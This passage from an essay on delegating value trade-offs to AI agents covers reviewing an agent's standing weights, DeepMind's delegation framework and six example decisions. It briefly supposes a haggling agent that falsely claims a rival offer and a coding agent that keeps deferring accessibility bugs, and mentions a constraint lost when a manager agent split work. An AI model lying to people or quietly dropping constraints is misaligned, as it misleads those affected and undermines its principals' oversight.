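Standing weights mean the agent has to ask fewer questions, but they can go out of date. A council's priorities may change after an election, and a new model may apply the same weights differently. Principals should therefore review standing weights on a schedule, and again whenever the model changes or the agent starts handling a new kind of case.

Councillors can check the agent's weights better by deciding a sample of past cases again, without seeing what the agent chose, than by reading the weights, because 0.6 looks as reasonable as 0.5. If the agent's weight leads to the wrong choice in one case in ten, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one such case. The council is more likely to find one if it samples close calls, since two weights that differ by 0.1 will usually lead to the same choice in other cases.

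The review takes a few hours, and each disagreement needs a second look because the councillors may have been inconsistent that day. If reviews are so frequent that anyone unhappy with a decision can reopen the weights a week later, the council also loses much of the benefit of having settled them.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the principal could also learn by repeatedly choosing whether to delegate and seeing which choice gives better results. In their simulations, this converged on the right policy when the payoffs did not vary too much. They consider it less useful as the stakes rise, since each mistake does more harm. It also requires the principal to observe the payoff, but a council never gets a score for how well it weighed safety.

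### DeepMind's framework

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a much broader set of rules for both people and agents that delegate to AI agents. They classify a task by eleven characteristics, including how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo the result and how easily someone can verify it.

Several of their rules resemble the ones above. Tasks that are short, predictable and unimportant fall below a "complexity floor", where negotiating and checking would take more effort than the task is worth, so the agent should just do them. This is the ask-or-act calculation applied to the whole process of delegation. If part of a task fails and the damage is reversible, the agent can reassign that part. If the failure is irreversible and serious, the agent must stop or call a person. Agents get standing permissions for routine work, but permission for high-stakes work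 covers only the task at hand and ends with it. When one agent passes work to another, it should pass on only the permissions that work needs.

They also want agents to show "dynamic cognitive friction", which means challenging requests that break no rule but are ambiguous in context. Otherwise, each agent in a long chain could pass a misunderstanding to the next.

Their most distinctive rule is "contract-first decomposition", under which a principal delegates a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting it until each piece has a suitable test. This works well for software, where a module either passes its tests or doesn't, but badly for trade-offs, because verification can establish that an agent applied a weight of 0.6 but not that 0.6 was right. The council could split the choice between the bridge and the depot into a cost estimate, a traffic forecast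 and a safety survey, and verify each of them, but none would address how much safety should count. The experiments with teams of agents also showed that a constraint can disappear when a manager divides up the work.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They want a person to specify the values in highly subjective tasks, and they say the best balance of cost, speed, quality and privacy depends on the delegator's preferences. But they say little about how people should form those preferences or avoid absorbing the agent's. Their framework is stronger on what each party may do than on who sets the priorities, and they published it as a proposal, without experiments.

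### Six decisions

The rules can be tested on six decisions that differ in their stakes and in whom they affect. Authority over a decision can be split between people and agents. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* points out that an agent can have the right to propose, carry out or stop something without the right to approve it.

| Decision | Who settles the trade-off | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
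| The order in which a coding agent fixes forty bugs | The agent, after one instruction such as "payments first" | Ask or act: a wrong order costs little and is easy to change |
| The price of a second-hand bicycle | The owner sets the lowest price and the agent haggles | Goals and means |
| Which patients a clinic sends to hospital | The clinic sets a range for the cost ratio, the agent handles clear cases and staff decide the rest | Escalation, with a review whenever the model changes |
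| How much small farms count in the cooperative's analysis | The board, before the analysis starts | Goals and means: the weighting is part of the goal |
| The bridge or the bus depot | The council, after hearing both cases | Escalation: the ranking flips within the permissible weights |
| Whether an ageing parent should move into a care home | The parent where possible, with the family | Committing first, then hearing both sides |

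People could reasonably disagree about every row. A software manager might object that an agent allowed to decide which bugs to fix first will keep putting off the ones that affect only blind users, since each looks minor. She could set a deadline for accessibility bugs or decide the order herself. The owner of the bicycle may not care how the agent haggles until it falsely tells a buyer that someone else has made an offer. Some owners would consider this normal bargaining, but those who would rather lose $20 than have the agent lie need to rule it out in advance.

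For the clinic, the dispute is about patients with a 9% to 33% chance of an emergency. A clinic with enough nurses may want staff to decide all of these cases. One with a long queue might choose a ratio of five, send everyone above 17% to hospital and use the nurses' time for treatment. Its patients would not have a person consider their case, but they might get care sooner.

An analyst might say that the board hired experts so it wouldn't have to think about how to weight farms. This argument is less convincing when the choice affects whose harvest counts than when it is purely statistical. But if the board understood the question and still left it to the analyst, the delegation would be legitimate.

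Councillors who accept that the bridge and the depot are on a par could still disagree about whether to hand over the decision. Some would say residents elected them to make public commitments like this one, whether to safety or to night-shift workers. Others would let the agent apply a published weight to every project of this size and spend the meeting on something else. The published weight becomes harder to defend if the same neighbourhood loses every time.

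Whether to move a parent into a care home is the decision fewest people would hand over, and the calculations help with it least, because nobody can say how many points a parent's independence is worth. An agent can still compare fees, check inspection reports and set out the best case for staying at home. But a daughter who has cared for her father for six years may already know what she thinks, feel too guilty to act on it, and ask the agent to tell her what to do. Someone who shares Chang's view would urge her to make the choice her own. Someone closer to Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit might say that she is entitled to hand the decision over, provided her father agrees, if he can still say what he wants.
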